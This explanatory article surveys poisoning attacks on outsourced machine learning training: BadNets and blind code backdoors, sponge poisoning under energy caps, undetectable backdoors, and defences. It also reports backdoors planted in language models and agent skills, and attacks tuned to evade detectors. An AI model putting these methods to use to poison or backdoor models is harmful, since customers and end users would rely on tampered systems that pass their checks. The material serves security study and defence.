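# Adaptive poisoning attacks on outsourced machine learning training

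## Outsourced training and what the customer can check

In outsourced training, a customer supplies data and a specification, and another party trains a machine learning model and returns it. The customer usually runs a few checks before accepting the model, mainly for accuracy. A dishonest trainer who knows the checks can tamper with the training so that the model passes them but still has a fault the trainer wants. Researchers have studied such tampering since 2017, first in image classifiers that misclassify pictures containing a secret mark, and later also in models that classify correctly but waste energy.

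### What training involves

A neural network is a mathematical function containing a large number of adjustable values, its parameters or weights. An image classifier takes in the pixels of a picture and puts out a probability for each label it can assign. With random parameters these probabilities mean nothing. Training adjusts the parameters with the help of examples that people have already labelled. A loss function measures the distance between the model's answers and the correct labels, and an honest trainer looks for the parameters θ that make the total loss L over the training data as small as possible:

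minimise over θ: L(θ)

The training objective is the quantity that training tries to minimize, in small steps. For each batch of examples, a program computes the gradient, which shows how the loss would change if each parameter rose slightly, and then shifts all the parameters a little in the direction that lowers the loss. Each shift is called a gradient update, and a run may need tens of thousands of them. The learning rate, which a person chooses in advance, scales the size of each shift.

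A model can do well on its training examples by memorising them, so practitioners hold back some labelled examples as validation data. They judge the model by its accuracy, the share of these held-back examples it labels correctly.

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) points out that finding the best parameters is intractable in general. Trainers therefore rely on approximate methods, which need a great deal of computing. Two honest runs on the same data normally end with different weights because the starting values and the order of the examples are random, so the customer has no single correct set of weights to compare the delivered file with.

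Cost is the main reason to outsource. Gu and colleagues wrote that training can take weeks of computing on many processors. As a small sign of the demand, they noted that two days before the 2017 deadline of NIPS, the largest machine learning conference, the price of an Amazon machine with 16 graphics processors reached its ceiling of $144 an hour. Customers may also lack the skill to train a good model, and *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives both reasons. The reason matters for security because a customer who only rents computing power can dictate the training procedure, while one who buys expertise has to leave it to the trainer.

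### Who controls what

In the arrangement Gu and colleagues described, the customer sends the trainer a training dataset and a description of the network: the number of layers, their sizes and the function each neuron applies. The trainer sends back parameters. The customer keeps a validation set that the trainer never sees. In *Backdoor Detection through Replicated Execution of Outsourced Training*, Jia, Wyllie and colleagues (2025) assume that the customer also prescribes the training procedure and its settings.

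A dishonest trainer can ignore such instructions and add examples, change labels, alter the learning rate, replace the loss function or set some of the weights by hand. The architecture is harder to change because the customer specified it and can check whether the delivered parameters fit. Any hidden behaviour therefore has to be encoded in the weights of the network the customer ordered.

Much poisoning research concerns a weaker attacker, who can only add bad examples to a dataset that someone else will use. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (Guo, Tondi and Barni, 2021) calls this partial control, and the dishonest trainer's position full control. An attacker with partial control might publish doctored images online and wait for someone to collect them. The images must look normal because the honest trainer may inspect them, and wrong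 labels are easy to spot.

This weaker attacker also faces a harder calculation. To choose the most effective bad examples, the attacker must predict what parameters an honest training run would produce from them, so one optimisation problem sits inside another. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a survey of poisoning, explains that the standard gradient-based solution takes time that grows with the cube of the number of parameters, which makes it impractical for modern networks without shortcuts. A dishonest trainer can instead optimise the parameters directly, using roughly as much computation as ordinary training.

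Outsourcing also removes some of the customer's defences. The survey sorts defences into six families, which differ in how well they work when the trainer is the suspected attacker.

| Family of defence | What the defender does | Position of a customer who outsources |
|---|---|---|
| Training data sanitisation | Removes suspicious examples before training | Can clean the data sent, but never sees the data used |
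| Robust training | Changes the procedure so that bad examples have less influence | Lost, because the suspect runs the procedure |
| Model inspection | Examines the finished model for signs of a hidden behaviour | Open, if the method needs no training data |
| Model sanitisation | Prunes or retrains the finished model | Open if the customer receives the weights and can pay for the computing |
| Trigger reconstruction | Searches for an input pattern that sets off a hidden behaviour | Open in principle |
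| Test data sanitisation | Filters inputs while the model is in use | Open, even if the customer can only send queries |

The sources differ slightly on whether data sanitisation is possible under outsourced training. The survey says it is possible in theory but warns that the trainer may tamper with the data afterwards. Guo and colleagues restrict it to partial control, and Jia and colleagues rule it out. The stricter reading fits a dishonest trainer better. Methods such as Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering look for poisoned examples that stand apart from the rest in the model's internal activity. A customer who runs them on the original, clean dataset will find nothing, because the customer never had the poisoned examples. Training methods with a mathematical guarantee against poisoning fail for a similar reason, since the guarantee holds only if the trainer actually runs the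 method.

### Integrity and availability

Poisoning means tampering with a model's training data or procedure so that the finished model has a fault the attacker wants. A dishonest trainer can carry out either of the two kinds that the US standards agency NIST (2025) distinguishes: data poisoning, in which the attacker controls some of the training examples, and model poisoning, in which the attacker controls the model and its parameters.

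Attacks on integrity make a model give wrong answers that serve the attacker. The main example is the backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen signal, called the trigger. A road-sign classifier with a backdoor might read ordinary stop signs correctly but report a speed limit when a stop sign has a certain sticker on it.

Availability attacks degrade a service for all its users. The classic kind lowers the model's overall accuracy, and NIST observes that ordinary performance monitoring usually reveals it. When training is outsourced, such an attack would rarely reach that stage, because a model with visibly poor accuracy fails the customer's validation. Cinà and colleagues conclude in their survey that an availability attack in this setting has to damage something other than accuracy. Sponge poisoning, for example, makes a model use more energy or time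 on every input without lowering its accuracy.

### The acceptance test

Gu and colleagues gave the customer one rule: accept the model if its accuracy on the held-out validation set is at least a target a*. The target may come from the customer's knowledge of the task, from a simpler model trained in-house, or from a service agreement with the trainer. Cinà, Demontis and colleagues (2022), in *Energy-Latency Attacks via Sponge Poisoning*, added a limit on energy use, which a customer might set to suit the hardware that will run the model. With "cost" standing for energy, running time or any similar quantity, the acceptance test reads:

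accuracy(θ) ≥ a* and cost(θ) ≤ c*

The customer keeps the validation set secret, which stops the trainer from fitting the model to the test answers, but the trainer can still estimate the model's score. If the validation examples resemble the training examples, the trainer can set aside some of the training examples, measure accuracy on them and expect a similar accuracy on the customer's test.

The accuracy rule measures an average over ordinary inputs, which a backdoor barely changes. Suppose a trigger appears by chance in one ordinary input per million. A validation set of 10,000 inputs then has about a 1% chance of containing an input with the trigger, and if it does, the error lowers the measured accuracy by 0.01 percentage points. A larger validation set would estimate the average more precisely but would still be a poor way to find the trigger.

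The cost rule has a different weakness. To set a tight cap, the customer must know what an honest model would use, which varies with the network and the data. Cinà, Demontis and colleagues note that this is hard to estimate without designing and training the model, which is the work the customer has paid someone else to do. The customer has no clean reference model, meaning one honestly trained to the same specification, and so will probably set c* with some slack that an attacker can exploit.

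### The attacker's problem

The trainer's task is now a constrained optimisation problem. Let H(θ) measure how well the parameters serve the hidden goal, for instance how reliably a trigger works or how many neurons are active on an average input. The attacker wants to

maximise over θ: H(θ), subject to accuracy(θ) ≥ a* and cost(θ) ≤ c*

Ordinary training software does not handle hard limits of this kind directly. The usual substitute folds the hidden goal into the training objective with a penalty weight λ:

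minimise over θ: L(θ) − λ·H(θ)

Each gradient update then both lowers the ordinary loss and raises H, and λ sets the weight of the hidden goal relative to the ordinary task. At λ = 0 the training is honest. As λ rises, the updates favour the hidden goal more, and past some point the model begins to make mistakes on ordinary inputs. Lowering λ restores accuracy but weakens the attack. For λ > 0, the attacker's objective is equivalent to maximising H(θ) − L(θ)/λ, so 1/λ is how much H must rise to offset a one-unit increase in ordinary loss.

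When the hidden goal is to increase energy use, the trainer must reduce λ if the model is too inaccurate or exceeds the customer's energy cap. When the hidden goal is a backdoor, the cap hardly matters because recognising a trigger need not use more energy, so accuracy is the limit that constrains λ. Some backdoor attacks have no explicit λ. The trainer mixes examples containing the trigger into the training data, and their share of the data determines how much weight the backdoor gets.

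The size of λ depends on the units of H, so the same value may describe attacks of quite different strength in different experiments. Cinà, Demontis and colleagues divide their energy measure by the number of parameters because the raw figure grows with the size of the network.

A penalty is also weaker than a limit. *Constrained Deep Networks* (2019), a general paper on training under constraints, notes that penalties do not guarantee that a model will meet a constraint and that their weights need careful tuning by hand. *Position* (2025), which argues for constraints over fixed penalties in deep learning, describes the fixed-penalty problem as a surrogate for the constrained one and recommends, among other methods, multipliers that change during training. In the sponge attack, λ stays fixed during training, although the attack's designers call it a Lagrangian term. The trainer learns only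 afterwards whether the model satisfies a* and c*, and if it does not, has to try another λ. These retries take computing time, but they do not protect the customer, who sees only the version that the trainer decides to deliver.

### Two meanings of "adaptive"

Cinà, Demontis and colleagues call their attack "adaptive" because the attacker can tune λ to the customer's limits. Most security research uses the word differently. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), a study of defences against manipulated inputs, defines an adaptive attack as one that an adversary builds after the defence has been completely specified, using knowledge of that defence. Jia and colleagues use the word this way when they test their detector against adversaries who know fully how it works.

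Separate names for the two kinds of adaptive attack avoid confusion. In a limit-adaptive attack, the attacker tunes the attack so that the model stays within the customer's stated limits. In a defence-aware attack, the attacker designs the attack with knowledge of the detector or audit that the customer will use. The attacker can find the limits in the contract, but the customer may keep the choice of detector private.

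The two are mathematically similar. A trainer who knows the detector can treat its alarm threshold as another constraint, alongside a* and c*. NIST describes this pattern in federated learning, where many parties jointly train a model by sending updates to a central server, and attackers get past the server's filters by adding constraints to their own optimisation problem. Each added constraint may weaken the attack, but how much has to be measured case by case.

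Showing that a limit-adaptive attack satisfies an energy cap doesn't show whether it would evade a detector that examines the weights. Similarly, when a detector catches attacks designed without knowledge of it, that is only weak evidence that it would catch attackers who know about it. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a set of guidelines for testing defences, calls success against non-adaptive attacks "necessary but not sufficient".

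### Passing a test and being undetectable

An acceptance test takes one or two particular measurements, whereas undetectability in the cryptographic sense means that no test the customer could run would reveal the attack.

Goldwasser and colleagues illustrate the gap with a bank that outsources the training of a loan classifier. The bank tests the classifier on held-out applications and finds its accuracy satisfactory. But the trainer has planted a backdoor that gets any application approved if a few insignificant digits are changed, perhaps in the requested amount, and can sell this service to applicants. The bank's spot checks will almost certainly not include an altered application.

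Their formal definitions compare the backdoored model with an honestly trained one. A backdoor is undetectable in the black-box sense if no efficient algorithm that can only query the models can find an input on which they differ. It is undetectable in the white-box sense if no efficient algorithm can tell the models apart even when given all their weights. If the honestly trained model would pass the acceptance test, a model with an undetectable backdoor passes too. But passing the test does not show that a backdoor is undetectable, since a model can satisfy a* and c* even if its backdoor is obvious from its weights.

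Goldwasser and colleagues showed that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a trainer can plant a black-box undetectable backdoor in any classifier. Their white-box constructions cover only two methods for training networks with a single hidden layer. With both methods, the trainer follows the prescribed algorithm on the prescribed data and tampers only with the random numbers.

Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, extended the white-box result to networks of many layers and strengthened it. The distribution of backdoored models is so close to that of honest ones that even a customer with unlimited computing power could barely tell them apart. The proof requires that the first layer be a fixed random matrix that strongly compresses the input, that the later layers neither stretch nor shrink differences between their inputs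 too much, and that the network's inputs be whole numbers from a bounded range. The backdoor is unusual in that it lets the trainer change an input with almost no effect on the output, rather than force a chosen label.

If sponge poisoning raises energy use noticeably above the honest level, it is detectable with white-box access, because anyone who has the weights and knows how active an honest model would be can count the extra active neurons. The customer who outsourced the training usually has the weights but no honest model for comparison.

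## Backdoors that pass an accuracy check: BadNets and blind backdoors

The simplest acceptance test only requires a minimum accuracy. Researchers have tried two quite different ways of getting a backdoor past it. Gu and colleagues (2017) assumed a dishonest trainer who controls the whole training run. In *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models*, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2020) considered a programmer who tampers with a training library but never sees the customer's data or the finished model.

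### BadNets: digits with a bright pixel

Gu and colleagues began with MNIST, a standard collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. Without a backdoor, their network labelled 99.5% of the digits correctly. It had two convolutional layers, which scan an image for small visual patterns. The trigger was either one bright pixel in the bottom right corner or a small pattern of bright pixels there. They had checked that this corner is dark in every ordinary image, so no ordinary digit could set off the backdoor.

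BadNets planted its backdoor by copying a random share of the training images, adding the trigger to the copies, giving them false labels and training the network on the enlarged set. In some cases, training converged only after a change to the learning rate or batch size, which a dishonest trainer is free to make.

One version of the backdoor makes the network classify one particular digit as another, and Gu and colleagues built all 90 combinations. The error on ordinary digits was at most 0.17 percentage points above the honest model's, and in some cases 0.05 points below it. The backdoor failed to produce the false label on at most 0.09% of triggered images. A second version labels every triggered digit as the next one up, which is harder because the network must still recognise the digit before it can shift the label. This network misclassified 0.48% of ordinary digits, against 0.50%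 for the honest model, and the backdoor failed on 0.56% of triggered ones.

The result was not obvious in advance, because the customer fixes the architecture. An attacker who could redesign the network might add a second network to detect the trigger and a third to supply the false labels. Gu and colleagues found that the ordinary network could learn to do both without these additions. Some filters in its first layer appeared to respond only to the trigger.

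As Gu and colleagues raised the share of triggered images, which stands in for the penalty weight λ, the model made more errors on ordinary digits and the backdoor failed less often. A share of 10% was already enough for the attack to succeed.

### BadNets: stop signs with a sticker

The second experiment used Faster R-CNN, a network that finds objects in a photograph and then labels them. Gu and colleagues trained it on 8,612 images of US traffic signs, labeled as stop, speed-limit or warning signs. The triggers were a yellow square, a picture of a bomb and a picture of a flower, each about the size of a Post-it note on the sign. For each trigger, they trained one model to label a stop sign bearing the trigger as a speed-limit sign, and another to give any sign bearing it a random wrong label. They reported the random-label results only for the yellow square.

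| Trigger and hidden behaviour | Accuracy on ordinary images | Success on triggered images |
|---|---|---|
| None (honest model) | 90.0% | – |
| Yellow square, stop sign read as speed limit | 89.3% | 90.3% |
| Bomb, stop sign read as speed limit | 87.1% | 94.2% |
| Flower, stop sign read as speed limit | 90.2% | 93.7% |
| Yellow square, any sign given a wrong label | 86.4% | 98.7% |

The last figure slightly overstates the effect of the backdoor, because a sticker also makes a sign harder to classify. The honestly trained model's accuracy fell to 82.0% on the same images.

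Gu and colleagues describe these accuracies as good enough to pass validation, but whether a model passes depends on the target a*, which they did not set. A customer who asks for 85% would accept all four backdoored models, while one who asks for 89% would reject two of them. With the bomb trigger, accuracy on ordinary speed-limit signs was 76.3%, against 88.3% for the honest model, a larger loss than the averages show. A customer who sets a target for each category would have a better chance of rejecting that model. There was only one model for each trigger and behaviour, so some of these gaps may be chance differences between training runs.

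The researchers also tested the attack on a stop sign near their office. They stuck a yellow Post-it note on the sign and photographed it, and the model labelled it a speed limit sign with 95% confidence.

### What survives retraining

Customers often adapt an existing model to a new task instead of training their own, a practice called transfer learning. To simulate this, Gu and colleagues retrained the US model that mislabels any sign with a yellow square, using clean images of Swedish signs in five categories. Following common practice, they kept the convolutional layers and retrained the rest from scratch. For comparison, they did the same with the US model that had no backdoor.

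The backdoor survived in a weaker form. The Swedish model no longer misclassified nearly every triggered sign, but its accuracy fell by 13.3 points when the yellow square was present, compared with 2.5 points for the clean Swedish model. The backdoor survived because the customer kept layers of the US model that responded to the trigger. In the last convolutional layer, three groups of neurons became active only when the trigger was present, and they continued to do so after the retraining.

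Gu and colleagues then strengthened the connections into these neurons before handing over the US model, and repeated the retraining.

| US model that the customer starts from | Swedish accuracy, ordinary images | Swedish accuracy, triggered images |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 72.7% | 70.2% |
| Backdoored | 74.9% | 61.6% |
| Backdoored, strengthened 10 times | 71.3% | 49.7% |
| Backdoored, strengthened 20 times | 68.3% | 45.1% |
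| Backdoored, strengthened 100 times | 59.4% | 30.8% |

The strengthening factor trades ordinary accuracy for a stronger backdoor, as λ does. BadNets reports a 3% drop in ordinary accuracy from twentyfold strengthening, but its own figures show a drop of 4.4 points from the honest Swedish model. If the customer requires 72% accuracy, only the unstrengthened backdoor passes, while a target of 70% also allows tenfold strengthening. The attacker has to choose the factor without knowing the customer's new task or accuracy target, so success is much less certain than when tuning an attack to limits written in a contract.

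A customer who downloads a model also has to trust its source. Gu and colleagues found 22 entries in the Caffe Model Zoo, then the most popular collection of trained models, without a checksum, the short code that lets a user confirm a file is the original. Another model's published checksum did not match its file, and none of the 24 comments on its page mentioned this.

### A backdoor in the training code

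Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's attacker has far less control than a dishonest trainer. The attacker changes only the code that computes the loss in a machine learning library, then waits for someone to use the library. The attacker knows roughly what its users do with it, for instance that they classify photographs, but does not see their data, settings or resulting models. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov call such an attack blind. The attack matters for outsourcing because even an honest trainer who uses the library will deliver a backdoored model.

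Libraries of this kind are large and have many contributors. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov looked at three of the most popular, each with its own loss code for different tasks, and found that the automatic tests checked only the shape of the computed loss and not its value, which left human reviewers as the only protection against a malicious change.

During training, the altered code receives each batch of examples along with the model. It computes the ordinary loss, as it should. Then it makes copies of the examples, adds the trigger to them, assigns the attacker's labels and computes a second loss, which is low when the backdoor works. Finally it returns a weighted sum of the two:

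α·(ordinary loss) + (1 − α)·(backdoor loss)

The rest of the training program is unchanged and lowers this sum as it would any other loss. The training data on disk remain clean, so searching them for poisoned examples finds nothing.

### Balancing two losses without tuning

The weight α is hard for a blind attacker to choose. Unlike a dishonest trainer, the attacker gets only one try and cannot work out a good value in advance, because it depends on the data and the model. With a badly chosen weight, the model fails to learn either its ordinary task or the backdoor.

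Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov solved this with multi-objective optimisation, a family of methods for pursuing several goals at once. The method they chose, the multiple gradient descent algorithm, recalculates the weights as training proceeds. It computes a separate gradient for each loss, g₁ for the ordinary task and g₂ for the backdoor, and then finds the mixture of the two that is as short as possible:

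minimise over α between 0 and 1: ‖α·g₁ + (1 − α)·g₂‖²

A small example shows why the shortest mixture is useful. Take a model with only two parameters, and suppose that at some step g₁ = (3, 1) and g₂ = (−1, 1). The gradients disagree about the first parameter: lowering it reduces the ordinary loss but increases the backdoor loss. They agree that the second parameter should fall. The squared length of the mixture works out as (4α − 1)² + 1, which is smallest at α = 0.25. With a learning rate of 0.1, different weights have roughly these effects:

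| α | Mixed gradient | Squared length | Change in ordinary loss | Change in backdoor loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (honest training) | (3, 1) | 10 | −1.0 | +0.2 |
| 0.5 | (1, 1) | 2 | −0.4 | 0 |
| 0.25 | (0, 1) | 1 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| 0 (backdoor only) | (−1, 1) | 2 | +0.2 | −0.2 |

At α = 0.25, the conflicting parts of the two gradients cancel and the step lowers both losses. Equal weights would have left the backdoor loss unchanged, because the ordinary gradient is longer and dominates the mixture. Progress on the ordinary task is slower, with its loss falling only a tenth as much as it would in a step without the backdoor.

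In general, a sufficiently small step against the shortest mixture lowers both losses whenever any small step can, and the shortest mixture is zero when none can. The mixture corresponds to a penalty weight of λ = (1 − α)/α, which is 3 in the example and changes from step to step as the gradients change.

The blind attack has no access to the customer's target a*. It searches for steps that help both tasks, which tends to keep ordinary accuracy high, but it cannot check whether the finished model will pass. Strictly speaking, it is not limit-adaptive, because nobody tunes it to a stated limit.

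Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov compared automatic balancing with fixed weights on a model with two backdoors. Fixed equal weights for the three losses gave 94.5% accuracy on the ordinary task and 93–94% on the hidden ones. Automatic balancing gave 96.0% and about 95%. They state in the text that balancing improves ordinary-task accuracy by at least 3%, but these figures show a gain of about 1.6 points. They also tested only one set of fixed weights, so the comparison doesn't show how well tuned weights would perform. Automatic balancing is mainly useful to an attacker who cannot tune the weights.

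### How accurate the blind models were

The experiments covered four ordinary tasks. The largest used ImageNet, which has about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 categories, and the backdoor made the model answer "hen". The arrows in the table point from the result without the backdoor to the result with it.

| Ordinary task | Trigger | Hidden task | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy on hidden task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
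| ImageNet, trained from scratch | Nine-pixel pattern | Answer "hen" | 65.3% → 65.3% | 0% → 99% |
| ImageNet, existing model trained further | Nine-pixel pattern | Answer "hen" | 69.1% → 69.1% | 0% → 99% |
| ImageNet, existing model trained further | One pixel | Answer "hen" | 69.1% → 68.9% | 0% → 99% |
| ImageNet, existing model trained further | A toy placed in the scene | Answer "hen" | 69.1% → 68.7% | 0% → 99% |
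| Reading two-digit numbers | Pixel patterns | Add or multiply the digits | 95.8% → 96.0% | 1–10% → 95% |
| Counting faces in a photo | One pixel | Identify four people | 87.3% → 86.9% | 4% → 62% |
| Judging film reviews | A director's name | Call the review positive | 91.4% → 91.3% | 53% → 98% |

The largest drop in accuracy on ordinary inputs is 0.4 points. A customer could not distinguish that from the normal variation between training runs without a very precise estimate of how an honestly trained model would score.

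Some of the hidden tasks do much more than produce a fixed wrong label. When the number reader is shown a 73 with the right trigger, it answers 10 (the sum of the digits) or 21 (their product) instead of 73. The face counter has five possible outputs, and when the trigger is present they stand for four particular people and "none of them". Its accuracy on this hidden task is a modest 62%, but the attack has turned a harmless face counter into a model that recognises individuals.

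Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov made the attack defence-aware by adding a third loss that hides the backdoor from a chosen detector. This lowered ordinary accuracy by at most 0.9 points.

### Why a held-out test misses the backdoor

Held-out accuracy measures performance only on inputs like those in the validation set. In the digit experiment, no ordinary image has a bright corner, so even a very large validation set would contain no triggered digits. Once the model is in use, the attacker chooses some of its inputs, and the validation score does not measure how the model performs on them.

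A customer could try to compensate by testing altered inputs. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so brightening each one in turn would be easy and would probably expose the single-pixel backdoor. But exhaustive testing quickly becomes infeasible as triggers grow. There are more than 10³⁶ ways to choose nine pixels from a 224 by 224 image, even before considering their colours, so detectors that look for triggers in finished models have to search far more selectively.

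The film-review backdoor could pass an accuracy check even though its trigger occurred in the test data. The trigger was the name of Ed Wood, a director famous for bad films, and a few of the 5,000 test reviews mentioned him. The backdoored model classified such reviews as positive regardless of their content, but accuracy fell by only 0.1 points, or about five reviews. The backdoor needed no altered inputs, since anyone who mentioned Ed Wood in a review would set it off unknowingly. A customer could have found the problem by reading the individual errors, but would have had no reason to do so from the average accuracy alone.

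Gu and colleagues suggested looking for parts of the network that never become active during validation, and their traffic-sign model did have such neurons. They did not test the idea, which would require access to the weights and a way to judge whether an inactive neuron is suspicious.

### Checking the training computation

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov proposed a defence that examines the training run instead of the model. When software computes a loss, it records the operations between the inputs and the result in a computational graph, then works back through the graph to obtain the gradients. The blind attack has to pass extra examples containing the trigger through the model to compute its backdoor loss, and these passes add branches to the graph.

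An expert therefore builds, inspects and signs the correct graph for the model in advance, and the signed copy is distributed with the model's code. During training, a program checks that the actual graph exactly matches the signed one. It must do this at every iteration, because the attack can be highly effective even if it is active in only some of them. Counting the loss terms would not be enough, because the malicious code can compute its extra losses internally and return a single number.

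The defence asks a good deal of the customer:

- Somebody with the necessary expertise has to approve the graph, and presumably has to do so again whenever the model's design changes.
- The attacker must be unable to change anything except the loss code. In particular, the signed graph and the part of the program that updates the parameters must be out of reach.
- The customer must be able to rely on the comparison actually taking place.

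The authors acknowledged that code could escape the check if it updated the model without changing the graph, but they knew of no efficient way to do this while preserving accuracy. They built a prototype and illustrated how the graphs differ for one of their ImageNet attacks, but did not report a detection rate.

The defence is well suited to a customer who trains in-house with other people's code, or to an honest trainer who wants to protect customers from a compromised library. It offers little protection against a dishonest trainer, who runs the comparison and can skip it or falsify the result. It also would not catch the BadNets attack, which adds triggered examples to the training data and then trains on them as usual, with an ordinary graph.

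Training time and memory use are less reliable clues. The blind attack increases both, although the attacker can limit the increase by attacking only some batches or only a nearly finished model. To notice the difference, the customer would need to know how long honest training takes with the same hardware and settings. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov point out that many popular libraries have no such baseline.

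### Do the attacks still work?

BadNets remains highly effective in recent tests without defenses. *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints* (2026) reports success rates between 99.97% and 100% on ResNet18, a common image classifier, when 5% of the training data carried the trigger. In *SoK*, Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) tested four network designs on three datasets. The attack almost always succeeded on MNIST, 97–99% of the time on CIFAR-100 (small pictures in 100 categories), and about 80–83% of the time on ImageNet.

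The same experiments show that backdoors can reduce accuracy. On CIFAR-100, two of the four designs lost more than 8 points on ordinary images. ResNet-18, for example, fell from 76.9% to 68.5%. The other two were within a point of the honest models. These are averages over runs that poisoned between 0.5% and 20% of the data, and an attacker worried about accuracy would presumably stay near the lower end. Even so, some of these models would have failed an accuracy check with a threshold close to the honest level.

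The loss of ordinary accuracy also varies among object detectors. *BadDet+* (2026) attacked Faster R-CNN, the type of network used in the traffic-sign experiment, and made objects disappear from its output with 98.5% success. The detector's score on ordinary photographs fell from 37.0 to 36.1 on the usual scale of 0 to 100. The attack worked about as well on DINO, which scored higher without the attack, but DINO's score on ordinary photographs fell from 50.4 to 44.4.

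Researchers have applied the idea to language models. *BadSkill* (2026) hid backdoored models inside "skills", packages that extend what an AI agent can do. Across eight models, the backdoor worked 97.5–99.5% of the time on average, and accuracy on ordinary requests fell by at most 4.2 points. *Stealthy Backdoor Attacks against LLMs Based on Natural Style Triggers* (2026) used a writing style as the trigger. A biblical style set off the backdoor at least 97% of the time in four models, in an application the attacker had not known about when planting it.

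These studies give less information about the blind attack. Abad and colleagues mention code poisoning as a way to plant a backdoor, but all five attacks they ran poison the training data.

A customer who suspects a backdoor can try to repair the model, but results vary widely. *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* (2025) applied nine repair methods to a ResNet18 with a BadNets backdoor that had worked every time. The best method cut the backdoor's success rate to 1%, and the worst left it at 76%. Further training alone left it at 44%, which fits the earlier finding that a backdoor can outlast retraining. Scanning finished models for backdoors can work better. *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection* (Yu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) caught 97% of more than 5,000 backdoored models.

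On ImageNet, Abad and colleagues found only one defence that removed the backdoors and kept the models accurate. It picks out clean examples before training, so it cannot help against a dishonest trainer. The customer can still try to repair the delivered model, but cannot directly measure whether the repair worked, because measuring the backdoor's success rate requires the trigger.

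## Sponge poisoning under an energy limit

Unlike a backdoor, sponge poisoning affects every input. A customer who measures energy use therefore measures the attack's effect directly, so the attacker has to keep energy use below the customer's cap. Cinà and colleagues introduced the attack in *Energy-Latency Attacks via Sponge Poisoning*, a March 2022 preprint published in *Information Sciences* in 2025. They state that a dishonest trainer can maximise a model's energy use within any limit the customer sets.

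Sponge poisoning grew out of sponge examples, which are inputs crafted to make a model trained without tampering use more energy when it processes them. Crafting these inputs takes a lot of computation, and the model's operator may notice a stream of very similar queries. In sponge poisoning, the attacker does all the work during training instead.

### Hardware that skips zeros

Running a neural network is mostly multiplication. Each neuron multiplies the numbers it receives from the previous layer by its weights, adds up the products and passes on a result, its activation. Many networks then apply a function called ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. A zero adds nothing to the sums in the next layer, so some specialised chips skip multiplications by zero, and sometimes the memory transfers that go with them. If a neuron has 1,000 inputs and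 400 are zero, such a chip does 600 multiplications instead of 1,000.

The energy ratio is the energy a model uses on zero-skipping hardware divided by the energy it would use without skipping. A ratio of 0.75 means skipping saves a quarter of the energy, and a ratio of 1 means it saves none.

Poisoning cannot push the ratio above 1, which limits the damage. The architecture fixes the energy a model uses without skipping, so a model that would have a ratio of 0.75 without poisoning can use at most a third more energy with it. A customer can work out this worst case before training. If they buy enough batteries and cooling for a ratio of 1, sponge poisoning will never make them run short, but they will have paid for capacity that an unpoisoned model would not need.

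Sponge poisoning is much less of a threat to customers without zero-skipping hardware. In *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses*, a survey of attacks that slow models down, Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026) note that ordinary dense code on graphics processors generally does not skip scattered zeros. They also caution that extra computation does not necessarily increase running time proportionally, because moving data in and out of memory may take longer than the arithmetic.

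### Counting active neurons

The attacker wants as many non-zero activations as possible, so the hidden goal in the training objective is an energy term E. The trainer includes it in only a chosen share of the updates:

minimise over θ: (sum of L over all training examples) − λ·(sum of E over the chosen examples)

For most batches, the trainer updates the parameters honestly. For the chosen batches, the trainer also computes the gradient of E and moves the parameters to both lower the error and activate more neurons. The trainer doesn't change the pictures or their labels, so even a customer who could inspect all the training data would find no poisoned examples.

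Altering an update requires a second gradient, which roughly doubles the computation for that update. If the trainer alters 5% of the updates, the whole run needs only about 5% more computation.

E cannot simply be the number of non-zero activations. That number stays constant when an activation changes slightly and jumps when one leaves zero, so its gradient gives training no direction to follow. Cinà and colleagues used a smooth approximation, in which an activation φ contributes

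φ² / (φ² + σ)

to the count, where σ is a small positive number. A zero activation contributes 0 and a large one contributes almost 1. E adds up these contributions over all the layers.

Earlier work on sponge examples instead used the ℓ2 norm of the activations, which measures their overall magnitude as the square root of the sum of their squares. An example with four neurons and σ = 0.01 shows the difference.

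| Activations | Non-zero | Smooth count | Magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0.1, 0.5, 3 | 3 | 2.46 | 3.04 |
| 0, 0.1, 0.5, 6 | 3 | 2.46 | 6.02 |
| 0.1, 0.1, 0.5, 3 | 4 | 2.96 | 3.04 |

Doubling the strongest activation doubles the magnitude but uses no extra energy, since the chip was already doing that multiplication. Activating an inactive neuron does use extra energy, even though it barely changes the magnitude.

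The gradients differ in the same way. In the first row, the gradient of the smooth count is about 5 for the neuron at 0.1 and less than 0.001 for the neuron at 3. For the magnitude, the gradients are 0.03 and 0.99. Training on the magnitude therefore mostly strengthens neurons that are already strongly active, while training on the smooth count mostly strengthens barely active ones. A neuron that is silent for one picture is often weakly active for another, which is presumably how the attack also activates silent neurons.

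Cinà and colleagues tried both measures. When they used the magnitude, the attack failed, as the poisoned models used between 25% less and 1% more energy than honestly trained ones. It also made some models much less accurate, with one network's accuracy on face photographs falling from 77.1% to 18.9%.

The smooth count is sensitive to the choice of σ. If σ is too large, the formula counts active neurons inaccurately. If it is too small, the formula behaves almost like the exact count, and training can no longer optimize it. The attack raised energy use most at fairly small values between these extremes.

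### What the attack achieved

The experiments used two image classifiers, ResNet18 with about 11 million parameters and VGG16 with about 138 million, and three datasets. CIFAR10 contains 60,000 small colour pictures in ten categories. GTSRB contains photographs of German traffic signs in 43 categories. CelebA contains more than 200,000 photographs of celebrities, which the researchers sorted into eight categories by whether the person wears heavy makeup, is smiling and has a slightly open mouth.

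In the experiments, the attack altered 5% or 15% of the updates, with values of λ from 0.1 to 10. Choosing λ and σ took only 100 validation pictures per dataset, and repeating the analysis with more than 10,000 hardly changed the results. A dishonest trainer therefore needs little spare data to tune the attack.

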